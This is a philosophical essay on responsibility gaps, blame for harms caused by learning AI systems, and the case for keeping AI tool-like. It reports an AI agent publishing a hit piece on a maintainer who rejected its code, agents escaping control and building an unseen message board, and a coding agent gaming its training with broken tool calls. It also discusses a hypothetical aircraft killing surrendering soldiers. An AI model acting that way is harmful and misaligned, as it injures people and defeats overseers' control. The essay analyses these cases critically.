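# Responsibility gaps, meaningful human control and the case for designing AI as tools

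## The argument from blame to tools, and the terms it uses

A responsibility gap is a harm that seems to call for blame, although it would be unfair to blame any person or machine for it. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn, and philosophers now also use it for companies and committees. Some writers conclude that people should build AI systems as tools, so that a person always answers for what the systems do. Others hope to allow machines more independence and still keep people responsible for them, an aim called meaningful human control.

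A small case from February 2026 shows the difficulty. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library Matplotlib, turned down a code change from an AI agent (a program built on a language model that carries out tasks on its own) called MJ Rathbun. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*. Its operator later came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduces in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator describes a social experiment with very little supervision. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so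 no one company saw everything the agent was doing.

It is hard to say who is to blame for the post. The agent produced it, but resenting a program seems pointless. The model companies saw only fragments. The operator neither wrote the post nor asked for it, but ran the agent on a personality file with lines such as "Don't stand down" and left it running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. Even if the agent acted without direction, the operator's share of the blame depends on where the combative lines came from. If the operator wrote them, the attack was a predictable result of negligence or apathy, but if the agent had gradually rewritten its own file, as the default instructions encouraged, chance played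 a larger part and the operator seems less to blame.

### What "responsible" can mean

Part of the trouble is that the word "responsible" covers several relations between a person and an outcome. These relations usually occur together. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, gives the example of a drunk driver who hits a pedestrian. The driver caused the injury, deserves blame for it, and has to pay compensation and go to jail. With autonomous machines, one of these relations can hold without the others, so an argument about one may prove nothing about the rest.

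Causal responsibility means only having brought something about. A young child can be causally responsible for harm, and so can someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*. Neither is culpable. A person is culpable if they can fairly be blamed for a wrong because they meant the harm (intention), knowingly risked it (recklessness) or failed to take the care they owed (negligence). Culpability does not require that harm actually occur. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone is still culpable for driving drunk.

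Accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to those entitled to ask. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a doctor who relies on an opaque program and cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. Suppose the diagnosis is correct. There is then no wrong diagnosis to blame the doctor for, and the patient still lacks an explanation they had a claim to. Accountability can also fall due before anyone has settled the question of fault. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an attack by the company's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the state's complaints, as Smalley reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), is that OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. (Usage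 varies here. Some philosophers, following David Shoemaker, keep "accountability" for openness to blame and call the duty to give reasons "answerability", as the overview article *Responsibility Gaps* explains.)

Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and it often follows fault but does not require it. Under strict liability, a court can make a manufacturer pay for an injury the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen. Under vicarious liability, one person pays for what another did. Danaher thinks that such rules, or a social insurance fund, could compensate people harmed by robots. A victim might then be fully compensated for a harm for which nobody is culpable.

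Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to make sure things go well from now on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) retells an example from the computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn. A programmer had to make an X-ray device move up and down a pole to whatever height a technician set. The programmer treated this as a puzzle about poles and heights, and never considered that somebody might be in the way. A technician later set the device to tabletop height, not realising that a patient was still underneath, and it crushed the patient to death. Gotterbarn argues that computing professionals have a duty to think about such possibilities even where the law does not require it. That duty applies before anything has gone wrong, so an engineer can neglect it without ever hurting anyone.

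The argument for designing AI as tools is about culpability. Writers easily shift between this and other senses of responsibility. Danaher sees this shift in Matthias, whose comments suggest more concern with who will pay for the wrongs of machines than with who deserves blame for them. A legislature can make someone liable to pay by passing a statute, but it cannot make someone blameworthy that way.

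### Control, foresight and resentment

Philosophers usually give two conditions for a person to deserve blame. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia, describes each as necessary and the two together as sufficient. The control condition requires that the person had enough control over the outcome. The epistemic condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what might happen. Either can fail without the other. For example, a driver whose brakes fail may know exactly what will happen but be unable to prevent it, while someone who flips a switch may have full control of their hand but no idea that the switch will set off an explosion. The *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* mention a minority view, held by Alfred Mele and Neil Levy among others, that knowledge is part of control. On that view,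 nobody fully controls an AI system whose behaviour nobody can predict.

Both conditions can be met before the harm occurs. The drunk driver may be unable to steer or judge anything at the moment of the crash, but was able to do both when choosing to drink. An operator who sets up an agent and walks away is in a somewhat similar position. So the fact that nobody was in control when the harm occurred does not settle much about who is responsible.

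What someone "should have known" also changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an early computer worm, a piece of code that copies itself, which spread much faster than expected. Hardly anyone knew how worms behaved at the time, so it was debatable whether the programmer had been negligent. Today nobody would accept that excuse. There is a similar dispute in California, where the attorney general calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices, as Huo reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI officials told it of more than 80 occasions on which the company had lost control of its agents during testing. If many of those came before the attack, OpenAI would have a weak case for saying it was surprised.

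One influential explanation of why blame depends on control and knowledge starts from what blame is. Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, observes that if someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but only the contempt warrants full resentment. Philosophers call resentment, gratitude and forgiveness reactive attitudes, meaning responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show one another. On this view, blame is one of these responses, and lack of control or knowledge matters because it changes what an injury reveals about the person who caused it.

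Strawson sorts the pleas that calm resentment into two groups. "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" are excuses. If we accept an excuse, we see this particular injury differently but still regard the person as a full member of the moral community. "He's only a child" is an exemption. If we accept an exemption, we stop treating the person, at least for now, as someone to resent at all. We take up what Strawson calls the objective attitude and see the person as somebody to be "managed or handled or cured or trained".

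MJ Rathbun's operator offers an excuse, but it may be a poor one, because not bothering to look can itself show disregard for the people affected. The natural plea for the agent is an exemption. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) defends the objective attitude towards AI systems on this basis, and concludes that such systems do not undermine our practice of holding people responsible.

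Not everyone accepts Strawson's starting point. Moritz Schlick held in 1930 that asking who is responsible means asking where a reward or punishment would do some good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups this view with other forward-looking accounts. On Schlick's view, a harm with no one to blame would be a lost opportunity for deterrence, while someone who thinks that wrongdoers deserve blame whatever good it does would say that blame is due but nobody can be given it.

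### Machine autonomy, moral autonomy and tools

Engineers and moral philosophers mean different things by "autonomy". Machine autonomy is the range of things a system can do without human input. It comes in degrees, which Danaher illustrates with examples from Thomas Hellström. A landmine has very little, because it can only detonate in response to pressure. A self-driving car has far more, because it can brake, turn and accelerate in many surroundings. A military drone that a pilot flies from the ground may have no autonomy, even if it looks like a robot.

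Moral autonomy is the capacity to act on one's own thoughts and motives and to control one's behaviour accordingly. An adult has more of it than a child, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers deny that present computers have the kind of moral agency that would make them responsible. A wide range of actions does not show that a system understands right and wrong. A responsibility gap is possible only because moral autonomy differs from autonomy in the engineers' sense. A machine that is highly autonomous in the engineers' sense but lacks moral autonomy can do great harm without deserving blame.

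The landmine also shows that a system can act without human input and still leave no responsibility gap. Nobody steers a mine once soldiers have buried it, but the soldiers are clearly to blame when it kills a farmer, because they knew what it would do. The puzzling systems are those that act without human input and also do things their makers and users could not have predicted.

Every AI system, including MJ Rathbun, is a tool in the broad sense used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* ("tools made and used by humans"). The argument from blame needs a narrower sense. As a first approximation, a tool-like system is one whose purposes people set and whose conduct stays within what an identified person directs, understands and can stop. The drone flown by its pilot fits this definition, but Rathbun fits it only partly. A person gave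 Rathbun a general purpose (find bugs in scientific software and fix them) and could have switched it off, but that person did not direct the post and had not read it, and for a while nobody could identify them. Danaher argues that if robots were little more than tools, the people controlling them would be to blame and there would be no responsibility gap.

### The argument in six premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

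(1) It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.

(2) Learning, autonomous systems cause some harms over which no person had that control and foresight.

(3) It is not fair to blame the systems themselves.

So some harms leave no one to blame.

(4) That is a serious moral cost.

(5) Keeping AI tool-like would restore the missing control and foresight.

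(6) No less costly remedy would do as well.

So there is reason to design AI as tools.

The intermediate conclusion needs some care, because many harms are no one's fault and don't seem unjust to anyone. The standard example is a storm that destroys a house despite every reasonable precaution. Johannes Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap, which *Responsibility Gaps* discusses, explains how machines differ. A gap occurs when something with at least a minimal capacity to act does a thing, no one is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been. A storm lacks even that minimal capacity, but an AI agent arguably has it, and a person who had written the post about Shambaugh would clearly have been responsible for it.

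A gap also differs from a case where nobody can find the culprit. The operator's anonymity protected them from blame, but if they were negligent, they were culpable all along. *Responsibility Gaps* counts a shortfall of blame as a gap, even where some people bear part of the blame. For example, when a ferry sank in the English Channel in March 1987 and nearly two hundred people drowned, the official inquiry found that the company had extremely sloppy routines, but the courts could not identify individuals who were seriously enough at fault. Premise (2) is the stronger claim that in some cases no person meets the conditions at all.

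The argument's parts come from different writers. Matthias is the main source for the claim in (2) that learning takes control away from people. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci restate his view, society must either keep using learning systems and give up on holding people responsible for what the systems do, or preserve human responsibility and give up the systems. Designing AI as tools is a milder course, since it would keep the systems but curb their independence. Robert Sparrow, writing about autonomous weapons in 2007, argued that neither people nor machines could fairly be blamed for some killings. Danaher's concern is the retribution gap, which arises when people want to punish someone for harm a robot caused but no one deserves the punishment. Danaher accepts that robots will open such gaps and still does not object to building them, so a person can accept (1) to (3) without accepting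 the rest of the argument.

Premises (1) and (3) have the widest support, at least for present systems. Premise (2) is the most contested of the first three, because many philosophers think that if we look closely at what developers, commanders and operators knew and could have done, we will nearly always find someone to blame. Much of the remaining dispute is about premises (5) and (6), namely whether a system can stay within one person's understanding and still be worth having, and whether better law, or meaningful human control over less tool-like systems, would fill the gaps with fewer drawbacks. Premise (4) is disputed even among people who agree that the gaps are real, some of whom doubt that filling them is urgent.

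## How learning is said to take control away from people

Premise (2), that nobody could sufficiently control or foresee some of the harms that learning systems cause, comes mainly from an argument about operating manuals in Matthias's *The responsibility gap*. In Matthias's account, a manufacturer uses the manual to hand control of a machine to its operator. The manual describes what the machine will do in normal use, so an operator who follows it can handle the machine predictably. Responsibility moves with control, so an operator who switches the machine on accepts responsibility for the results as long as the machine behaves as specified. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

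The manual can be unwritten, since candles come without instructions and everyone knows how to use them. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down the house, Matthias holds that person fully responsible. If the candle explodes, he holds the manufacturer responsible, because people do not expect candles to explode and the user had no control over it.

Matthias accepts that sometimes nobody is responsible. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. We would not blame the technician or anyone else, and society would absorb the loss through taxes or insurance. But Matthias worries about a growing class of machines that keep changing after they leave the manufacturer. No manual can list what such a machine will do once it has learned from its surroundings, so the manufacturer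 loses control of it without the operator gaining any.

### Four machines

Matthias's first case is the Mars vehicle again, now with a navigation program that learns. The program stores video images of the ground the vehicle has crossed, records how hard each crossing was, and uses this data to judge new ground. The vehicle falls into a hole. The operator escapes blame because no manual command sent it there. The programmer also escapes blame because the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and the choice of route that led to the fall depended on data the vehicle collected after landing.

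The second example is a lift system that adjusts its own settings to suit the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the algorithm will eventually reach the shortest overall waiting time. But the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this wait, because the system had been changing its own settings.

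In the third case, a program looks for lung cancer in microscope images of biopsies, in places with no senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, at the price of more false alarms, and a false alarm can cost a healthy patient money and a great deal of fear. The programmer escapes blame for having moved the errors to the less dangerous side, provided everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. (Matthias dismisses the idea of having an expert check each result, since the program exists for places without experts. That matters later for the question of what a tool can be.)

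The fourth is a robot pet, an imagined successor to Sony's AIBO, that experiments with its walking style and learns that galloping saves battery. It runs into a small child and injures them. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer, the parents or nobody is responsible, but gives no verdict here.

Of these cases, the vehicle and the lift fit the argument best, because what they learned in use led to the harm. The cancer program's designers foresaw false alarms and accepted them for a good reason. Their excuse is that they did nothing wrong, which would apply equally to a program that never learned anything. The robot pet is the weakest case for a responsibility gap, because a company that lets a robot experiment with its gait in homes with children could foresee collisions and limit the robot's speed.

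A real Mars rover has since followed routes planned by AI, with little doubt about who was responsible. In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance drove 210 metres and, two days later, 246 metres along routes planned by a generative model. The signal delay makes live steering impossible, but before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. If the rover had fallen into a hole, there would have been people who could be asked to explain why.

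### From coder to creator

The cases rest on a history of programming in which the programmer gives up one kind of control after another. The history starts with the coder, who writes every statement of a program and can inspect or change any of them. Anything that goes wrong is the coder's error, and the coder can rightly be blamed for it.

In symbolic systems, such as the expert systems that once diagnosed motor faults, the programmer supplies facts and rules, and the machine searches for conclusions. The programmer therefore loses control over the order in which the steps run. Matthias does not consider this loss very serious, because people can still read the stored rules and correct a bad one.

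With neural networks, people lose the ability to read what the system has stored. A network stores what it has learned in a large table of weights, numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons affect one another. Training adjusts these weights until the outputs are correct. The trainer can try the network on test cases, but cannot look up what it has learned or, worse, what it has failed to learn.

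Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results, also undermines testing. The systems Matthias has in mind keep learning during use, so a system may have changed since it was tested.

In genetic programming, the computer writes the program instead of the designer. It generates many candidates, discards the failures and recombines the successes over many generations. The designer of a neural network still chooses its architecture and decides what its inputs and outputs mean, but in genetic programming, according to Matthias, the designer loses "even this minimal amount of control". Mobile agents, which include web crawlers and robots, also act out of their creator's sight, so the creator may not learn of a fault until long after it could have been stopped.

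By the end of this sequence the programmer has become a "creator of software organisms", and much of the lost control has passed to the environment, meaning the people and situations the machine learns from. The description is good, but it does not separate the abilities to write, read, test and interrupt the machine's behaviour, and a person can have some of these without the others. Someone who cannot read a network's weights may still be able to test the network, limit what it is connected to and switch it off. Matthias never says how much control is enough to satisfy premise (1).

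Two further claims are meant to answer the suggestion that people should just build these machines better or watch them more closely. One is that a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. If a week-long conference fills the 34th floor, a good lift system will learn to keep idle lifts there, and when the guests go home it has to learn by trial and error that this no longer helps. A designer who removed every such mistake would also remove the learning. This does not excuse every mistake, since a designer can often choose where the trials happen and how much damage they can do. For example, a designer could let the system experiment with where lifts wait but not with their braking distance.

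Matthias also claims that human supervision is often impossible. A supervisor cannot correct a machine that has better information, as a radar-based flight control system may have. Nor can a person keep up with a machine that handles too many variables too fast, such as the controller of sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower. Matthias adds that society cannot do without such machines, because simpler programs cannot handle the tasks. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes a similar difficulty in supervising today's agents, which can string several decisions together so that by the time a person sees the result, it is too late to intervene.

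### What the footnotes concede

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, a choice stated in the first footnote. This makes the conclusion seem broader than it is, because a lift manufacturer who does not deserve blame could still be legally liable for the missed meeting.

Another footnote allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers. Matthias calls this "a different point", but it may be the most important one, because selling the lift is an ordinary human decision that the seller controls. Gong (2025) bases a general answer on decisions of this kind. When nobody seems responsible, Gong would look first to whoever voluntarily made the situation uncontrolled and expected to benefit from it, and holds that every supposed gap contains at least one such person. That may well be true, but controlling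 a decision does not make it wrong. Matthias can still say that blaming the manufacturer would be unfair if it warned the buyers, tested the lifts and had no safer system to offer.

The footnote on statistics is harder to defend. A manufacturer may know that 97% of its lifts run within 1% of their best performance. Matthias says this is not a "useful answer to the responsibility question", because it does not guarantee that a given lift will make no errors. But people can foresee a risk without a guarantee, and they often foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular instance. Critics of the gap take this point much further. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that in product liability cases manufacturers' internal risk assessments routinely serve as evidence of the hazards they knew or could have known about. The executive's lawyer could use the 97% figure in the same way.

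In *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (The Irish Times, 2023), Matthias says the responsibility gap is widening into a "responsibility abyss" as people use more AI that works in unpredictable ways. But he says "AI is not our main problem", and points to large companies and rich people who already escape responsibility without it.

### Agents that do not learn in use

The lift case depends mainly on the lift continuing to learn while in use, which most language models do not do. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer usually trains a model once and then freezes it. The weights that users get can therefore be exactly the ones the developer tested.

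One exception is Composer, a coding agent that the software company Cursor retrains on users' responses, with new versions released as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two unintended behaviours that resulted. At one stage the training process discarded any example with an invalid tool call (a botched request to read a file or run a command), so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was never penalised for code it had not written. The engineers corrected both behaviours, and they test each new version before releasing it. Composer therefore resembles the adaptive lift, except that the company can block each new version before release.

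Fan and colleagues let a model with 27 billion parameters edit its own weights without any training run. Its best edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 mathematics problems it had not seen. Two smaller models in the same family broke when they edited their own weights. Each experimental session started from the original weights, but a deployed system that routinely edited its own weights would come close to what Matthias feared from genetic programming.

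A model with frozen weights can still behave in surprising ways, some of which come from its training. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to rewards the company had unknowingly given while training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, and later training spread the habit elsewhere. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 by the time it found the cause, and that model picked up the habit too. The goblins did no harm, but a more dangerous habit could presumably arise in the same way. OpenAI did find and remove the faulty reward, which is more than one would expect from Matthias's description of such systems as opaque.

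A language model's output also depends on chance. The model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the output should in theory always be the same. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents in twelve configurations, ten times on each of 500 programming tasks, and found that results varied even at temperature zero because of small differences in how the hardware and software carry out the calculations. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and ended up with different strategies. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once, but only 15.5% all five times. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), an agent given the same task three times produced three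 entirely different solutions.

Instructions add more variation. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) gives the example of a person who might type "What is the capital of Scotland?" or just "capital scotland" without thinking about the difference. An agent also has standing instructions, such as MJ Rathbun's personality file. The context keeps growing too, because whatever a model writes becomes part of what it later responds to. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) lists this feedback as one reason a model's behaviour may become less consistent over a long exchange. If an agent can edit its own standing instructions, as Rathbun could, it has something very like learning in use, with the changes stored in a text file. Much of Matthias's point about the environment then applies again, although the agent's owner can at least read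 the file.

Interaction with other agents is also said to reduce people's control. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions a message board that OpenAI's agents built for themselves, which researchers discovered only later. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility is spread across owners, users and designers in a way that is hard to untangle.

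*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's argument directly to language-model agents and concludes that developers cannot be responsible because they cannot predict what an agent will do. That seems too quick, because several of the inputs the paper lists, including the system prompt and the user's prompt, usually have a human author, and somebody also decides which tools to connect. More people influence such an agent's behaviour than the lift's, even if each has only part of the control. It may be very hard to reconstruct afterwards who contributed what, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) warns that developers may be unable to tell whether a failure came from a defect, random sampling or the environment. These are difficulties about evidence, not a responsibility gap. The randomness is also known in advance, so a company that deploys an agent with a 15.5% record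 of succeeding five times out of five has good reason to expect failures.

### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to replace this kind of argument with a proof. They model a group of people and AI agents as a network, with an arrow wherever one member's output influences another. Their theorem concerns loops that contain at least one person and one AI agent, such as the loop formed when a doctor acts on a program's advice and feeds the results back into it.

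Each AI agent gets two scores between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy ranges from 0, if the supervisor's beliefs reveal everything about the agent's beliefs, to 1, if they reveal nothing. The agent's compound autonomy is the product of the two scores, and Λ is the lowest compound autonomy among the AI agents in such loops.

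Tibebu and Shemtaga then divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares, which AI agents can hold as well as people. They require four things of any legitimate division:

- Attributability: only those who causally affected the outcome get a share.
- Foreseeability Bound: nobody's share is larger than the probability of that type of outcome, given what they did and what they knew at the time.
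- Non-Vacuity: at least one share reaches some fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The proof takes an outcome that only the members of one loop can affect. By Attributability, they must hold all the shares. To foresee the outcome, each member has to predict at least one autonomous agent, and from this Tibebu and Shemtaga derive that nobody's foresight can exceed 1 − Λ. With *n* members in the smallest loop, the shares therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). Completeness requires them to reach 1, which is impossible whenever

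Λ > 1 − 1/*n*.

For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.667. In one of the paper's examples, a clinic's diagnostic program informs a treatment program, which advises a physician, who sends updates back to the diagnostic program. The two programs have compound autonomy of 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255 and 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175, so Λ is 0.175. Each member can hold a share of responsibility of up to 1 − Λ, or 0.825, so the three shares can easily add up to 1. For a group of three trading agents with Λ at 0.621, the shares can only just reach 1, since 3 × 0.379 is 1.137. If Λ were 0.7, the three could hold at most 0.9, leaving a tenth of the responsibility with nobody. If there is no loop, for example where officials review an AI system's drafts and it does not react to their reviews, the theorem does not apply at any level of autonomy.

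The formula matched the outcome in all 3,000 groups that Tibebu and Shemtaga generated by computer. As they acknowledge, this shows only that the model is internally consistent. They have not yet measured the autonomy scores of deployed systems, which are needed to tell whether any of them is above the threshold.

A critic should reject the Foreseeability Bound. Suppose someone loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger, who dies. The probability of death was one in six, so the bound limits the shooter's responsibility to a sixth. Completeness then fails, although the case involves a single wrongdoer and no AI. But nobody would say that five-sixths of the blame belongs to no one. Knowingly running a small risk of something terrible can be enough for full blame. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend the bound partly by appeal to a rule in tort law that scales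 liability to the probability that the defendant caused the harm. That rule deals with doubt about who caused a harm, not with how likely the harm looked beforehand.

Completeness is also doubtful, because blame need not be divided into shares of a fixed total. Two people who plan a murder together can each be fully to blame for it. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) keeps the idea of a total but holds institutions responsible for the share that individuals cannot bear, if those institutions had the authority and capacity to close the gap, for example through standards or monitoring, and failed to do so. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves suggest that giving responsibility to coalitions might restore a full allocation.

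The theorem also fits badly with premise (3), that it is unfair to blame machines. If the two programs in the clinic cannot hold shares, the physician is the only one left in the loop and can carry at most 0.825. That would leave a shortfall in a clinic that Tibebu and Shemtaga classify as safely below the threshold, and in any loop with a single human whenever Λ is above zero.

The proof also mistakenly omits the base rate, meaning how often an outcome happens anyway, from its limit of 1 − Λ on foresight, although a related bound in the paper's appendix includes it. Suppose a certain kind of trading loss occurs on nine days out of ten. A trader who cannot predict any of the agents' moves should still expect a loss tomorrow with a probability of about 90%, but at full autonomy the proof puts the trader's foresight at zero. The stated threshold therefore does not follow for common harms. The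 base rate is the same statistical knowledge that Matthias set aside in the footnote about lifts.

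## Whether the programmer, the commander or the machine can be blamed

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) imagines a machine that does wrong on purpose, whereas Matthias's machines cause harm while learning to do a job better. A military aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft knows this and bombs them deliberately, without having mistaken its target or misunderstood its orders. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it wants to frighten other troops or avenge robots that the enemy destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

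The aircraft bombs deliberately, not through a malfunction, so the decision seems to be its own. If a bomb had merely gone astray, the case would resemble a shell that lands off target, and Sparrow accepts that the officer who ordered the firing is responsible for such shells. Sparrow holds that an autonomous agent acts from ends it has in some sense chosen, so nobody else can be responsible for what it does. A footnote calls this an oversimplification, because other people can share responsibility by helping or by setting up the situation. The aircraft is autonomous in a stronger sense than the engineers' one, since it forms and revises its own goals. Sparrow does not think any weapon of 2007 was like this, and treats the cruise missiles of the time as ordinary long-range weapons.

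### Whether someone must answer for every death

Just war theory includes rules for how to fight, such as the rule that soldiers must not target civilians. Sparrow thinks these rules presuppose a further condition, that it must be possible to hold someone morally and legally responsible for each death in a war.

One reason to require that someone be responsible for killing in war is respect for the enemy. Killing people when nobody can answer for the decision treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The other reason is that if nobody can identify the people responsible for war crimes, nobody can prosecute them, and armies will probably behave worse in war. The two reasons require somewhat different kinds of responsibility. A general could be accountable to the relatives for sending the aircraft, and explain why the army sent it, without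 being culpable for the bombing, but a prosecutor needs someone who is culpable.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that someone must be to blame for every wrongful death. They give the example of a bridge that collapses. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. If it collapses because someone drove a seven-ton truck over it when it was marked for five tons, the driver is to blame. But nobody is to blame for the deaths if it collapses after rain so heavy that it comes once in 300 years, and building a stronger bridge would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the reliability that a system ought to have its tolerance level, and point out that nobody deserves blame for failing to provide more than that.

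They apply the same idea to weapons. An army may use robots that will sometimes kill civilians, provided the robots put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human army would and the risk is as low as technology allows. It might then be permissible to use robots that attack, say, one civilian for every hundred combatants, and no one would be to blame for the civilians' deaths.

One obvious objection is that the army protects its own soldiers at the expense of foreign civilians. Simpson and Müller answer with an example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman. Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy lowers the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million of them but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. Expected deaths fall to 11, but the policy makes some people safer by putting others in more danger. Another policy removes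 the risk for 10 million people and halves it for the rest. Expected deaths fall to about 10, and everyone is safer than before, though some benefit more than others. Robots that meet the two conditions are like this second policy, because soldiers no longer risk their lives and civilians are in less danger too.

Sparrow can accept much of this, since he grants that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody can justly be held responsible for a death. He objects to weapons whose nature makes such deaths typical. If the aircraft really chooses its own targets, then by Sparrow's reasoning its commander is no more responsible for its lawful killings than for its crimes, so nobody is responsible for any death it causes.

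It is also hard to treat a deliberate killing as an engineering failure. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* imagines a battalion so well trained that it endangers civilians less than earlier soldiers did. If one of its members murders a prisoner, we still blame that soldier, however good the battalion's record. Simpson and Müller's test may show that an army was right to use a weapon, but not who, if anyone, is to blame when the weapon commits a crime.

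The argument from respect is less secure. Simpson and Müller think convention largely decides which ways of killing are disrespectful. Few people now find artillery more insulting than a sword, and Simpson and Müller expect people to get used to robots too. Sparrow later conceded, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), that the theoretical case for calling autonomous weapons "evil in themselves" is weaker than some critics had maintained, though still strong enough to justify a ban. A response with the same main title, also from 2016, denies that autonomous weapons differ from accepted ones in the respect they convey.

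### The programmer

Sparrow thinks the programmers are to blame only if they were negligent, and gives two reasons why they might not be to blame. They may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle takes on the risk. More importantly, they built the aircraft to learn and to make choices they could not predict. Sparrow compares them to parents, whom we do not hold responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

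The comparison works better for some versions of the bombing than for others. In a footnote, Sparrow explains that the aircraft's "reasons" might just result from weighing objectives its programmers gave it, such as preserving friendly forces or attacking enemy morale. Killing prisoners is a fairly obvious way to pursue both. Programmers who gave an armed aircraft those objectives without forbidding it to attack people who surrender would be negligent, even if they could not predict when such an attack would happen. If they built in the prohibition and tested it thoroughly, but the aircraft later abandoned it for reasons of its own, they are much harder to blame.

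### The commander

Armies usually place responsibility with the officer who orders the use of a weapon. Sparrow finds this odd for autonomous weapons, because it treats "smart" weapons like artillery shells that may land anywhere. Unlike shells, these weapons choose targets, and a commander's orders influence that choice without determining it. At some level of autonomy, the commander would be blamed for a decision they did not control. Having a person approve each strike would avoid the problem for a while, but Sparrow expects military pressure to remove that check.

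But human soldiers also make decisions that their commanders do not control, and armies have long had ways of dealing with this. Schulzke (2013) argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military hierarchy limits the autonomy of everyone in it and distributes responsibility among its levels. If autonomous weapons operate within that hierarchy, their creators and their civilian and military superiors can be responsible for what the weapons do.

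Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, discusses Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and sister. Green had earlier told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman argues that Green's superiors were culpable for leaving him in a position to kill, and would have been negligent even if he had never harmed anyone. International law contains a similar idea. After the Second World War, the Japanese general Yamashita was executed for failing to prevent his troops' atrocities, and under the standard named after him, commanders are judged on what they should have known as well as what they knew.

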